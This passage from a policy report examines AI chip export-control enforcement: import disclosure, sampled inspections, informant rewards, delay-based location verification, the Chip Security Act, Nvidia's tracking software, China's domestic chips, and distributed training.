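Owners could still file false entries, and a serial number on a label is easy to copy. A chip that holds a secret key can prove its identity by signing a new message whenever an inspector asks. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly displayed non-working replicas, which could not have signed such a message.

Import disclosure is a cheaper measure that one country can adopt alone. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Officials can compare the two figures. An H100 server draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling, so a data centre that has imported 50,000 chips should draw at least 62 megawatts when they are all running. If it draws 20 megawatts, about 34,000 of the chips must be idle,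 in storage or somewhere else. The gap doesn't prove diversion, but inspectors can use it to decide which sites to visit.

The plan would miss importers that don't run data centres, unless Malaysia extends it to them. The minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has also urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. The same article describes Gigabyte servers with Nvidia hardware that turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a Malaysian customer, which it did not name.

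IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls on-site inspections effective but labour-intensive. Sampling can reduce the work at each site. If a tenth of a data centre's 10,000 chips are missing, an inspector who picks 30 at random from the list has a 96% chance of finding at least one gap:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

The larger expense is getting a trustworthy inspector to each site. BIS has too few agents, and IAPS notes that there is no system yet for accrediting outside auditors. Such a system would also have to stop sellers from choosing friendly auditors, a practice alleged in the Supermicro case.

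### Informants and fines

Large-scale diversion needs people to repackage servers, forge documents and arrange transport, and any of them could tell the authorities. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Some evidence suggests that rewards encourage reporting. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in US healthcare, where informants can often claim a share of the money recovered, and 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

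Rewards could also delay reports, because an informant whose payment depends on the size of the fine has a reason to wait while the violation grows. BIS already has more leads than it can handle, so extra tips would achieve little without more investigators.

Informants could make a seller's own checks more worthwhile. In the earlier example, a seller expected $30 million in profit from a $100 million order with a 30% risk of diversion, and faced a $200 million fine. Suppose it can spend $500,000 on checks that catch 80% of diversions with no false positives. The table compares its expected profit with and without the checks.

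| Chance that officials discover a diversion | Chance of proving the seller knew | Profit without checks | Profit with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | $27.0 million | $21.7 million |
| 25% | 80% | $18.0 million | $19.9 million |
| 50% | 80% | $6.0 million | $17.5 million |

With a 20% chance of proof, the seller does better by not checking. The November rule's presumption of knowledge could make checking the better choice, and a higher rate of discovery would increase that advantage. The fine is the same in all three rows, so a legislator could change the seller's decision without raising it.

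Much larger fines could make sellers refuse small customers or report everybody, as banks did. The law could limit this by reducing the fine for a seller that was deceived despite making proper checks, and by charging sellers for each report, as Takáts proposed.

### Measuring location by delay

A chip can also help show where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most discussed method. A trusted *landmark server* at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

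No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so

greatest possible distance = reply time in milliseconds × 150 km

Light travels more slowly in optical fibre, which limits the distance to about 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time. Suppose an operator says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore. If the chips were actually in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from Singapore, a reply would take at least 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

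| Reply time | Limit at the speed of light | Limit through fibre | Could the chip be in Hong Kong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km | No |
| 12 ms | 1,800 km | 1,200 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | Yes |

A slow reply proves little, because a busy network can delay a message from a chip that is in the right place. But a chip in Hong Kong can't shorten the delay to appear closer than it is, as long as its secret key stays inside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years.

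Location checks address diversion but can't show who is using a chip or what it is computing. If a Chinese company rents 800 H100s in Kuala Lumpur, the checks will correctly place them in Malaysia. A chip that has been switched off sends no reply, so the regulator would have to investigate chips that don't respond as well as those that appear to be in the wrong place.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

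The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to include the act in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

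The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepted periodic site audits, or certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controlled the chips, as alternatives to location checks. The bill still allowed these alternatives in November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review considers location checks the hardest of the three to evade.

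Industry has objected that tracking is untested and may not be workable. But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the House bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says it never put the statement in writing. Infobae also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, found location checks to be the cheapest of the three options. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the House bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, not counting what chipmakers and data centres would spend.

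Under the Chip Security Act, the government would learn that a chip had gone missing but could not turn it off. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill does not require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could connect.

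Meanwhile, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its own Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. By comparison, companies asked BIS for permission to send 3.4 million chips to China alone.

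Customers install Nvidia's software on their own servers, and it sends data about the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. In December 2025, Nvidia had demonstrated a location feature but not released it. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported at the time that the feature estimated a chip's position from communication delays. According to Nvidia's description of the released product, cryptographic proof of a chip's identity works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to an older generation.

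Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia had not been automatically receiving location data from every customer. Smugglers have no reason to install the software that sends this data, so its usefulness depends on Nvidia cutting off buyers whose chips stop reporting their location. Nvidia is also asking cloud customers for assurances that restricted companies won't use the chips remotely, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, because location data doesn't show who is using a chip.

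*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rated how close hardware-level measures are to practical use. The ratings are one researcher's judgements based on the literature.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | False records and missing chips | Usable now |
| Analysis of trade data | Resale through third countries | Usable now |
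| Chip registry | Chips lost from view after resale | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Chips moved to another country | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant counters of training compute | Developers' unchecked estimates | Needs research |
| Off-switches built into chips | Diverted chips that keep working | Needs research |

Counters on the chip would do the most to strengthen rules such as the EU's, because regulators could use them to check a developer's compute figure directly. They would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Both steps depend on US-controlled technology still dominating the market by then. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether tracking features could serve as backdoors, and such suspicions give foreign buyers another reason to prefer chips from elsewhere.

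### China's own chips

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years. By August 2026 Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero, according to The Standard. Chinese companies therefore have to get nearly all their new AI chips from domestic makers or smugglers, or rent capacity abroad.

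China's domestic share of its chip supply can rise even while the chokepoint is working. Suppose China imports chips equivalent to 1 million H100s in one year and makes the equivalent of another 500,000. If imports then stop and domestic output grows to 600,000, the domestic share rises from 33% to 100%, but the total supply falls by 60%. The control fails only once domestic output replaces the lost imports in both quantity and usefulness.

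Demand for chips in China still seems to exceed supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* cites a technology executive who said that domestic suppliers had sold out and that buyers were considering less powerful chips. Some of the domestic supply has depended on foreign factories. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

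How quickly China can catch up in chipmaking is uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one assessment that China is generations behind in chipmaking equipment and another that its newest chips are approaching recent Western designs. It also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own industry, while lax ones allow persistent evasion. If China catches up, chips made there will be outside US licensing and won't have to carry any American tracking feature.

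### Training at many smaller sites

Developers usually train large models in one place, but newer methods need much less communication between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, on about a trillion tokens took 6 × 10^22 operations by the usual formula, and training Grok-3 took an estimated 7,700 times as many.

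If these methods improve, they will weaken rules that depend on detecting a large cluster, such as the limit on linked data centres in the November rule. They will affect controls on chip sales less, because spreading a training run over many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they decide they must. Among the threats to that ability, he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips and distributed training difficult to reverse. He recommends tracking existing chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated, and encouraging small users to rent capacity so that chips stay in large data centres.

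Barnett doesn't say when the window will close, and argues that nobody could recognise a point of no return in advance. That is a reason to take inexpensive precautions now, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend. His standard is also demanding, because a ban on dangerous training could fail if one large group of chips stayed hidden. A rule that only requires developers to report large models can work despite more gaps.

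The contrary view is that the leading models still need clusters too large to hide. Barnett himself says that training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and the largest clusters are bigger than that. In 2025, xAI said it had about 200,000 chips in Memphis, and in October Amazon said Project Rainier, which it built for Anthropic, had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own AI chips. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^27 operations in 90 days would need about 325,000 H100s and 400 megawatts before cooling. Few companies have that much capacity. It would be visible in satellite images, and electricity companies would notice it.

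The newest models are easier to detect because training them takes so many chips, but reaching the same capability takes fewer chips each year. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. If the compute needed for the resulting capability falls to a third each year, and the improvements also work on smaller runs, about 1,200 chips would be enough after three years. After four years, about 400 would be enough, which is fewer than the 757 that a data centre can now provide to Chinese companies without a licence under section 744.24.
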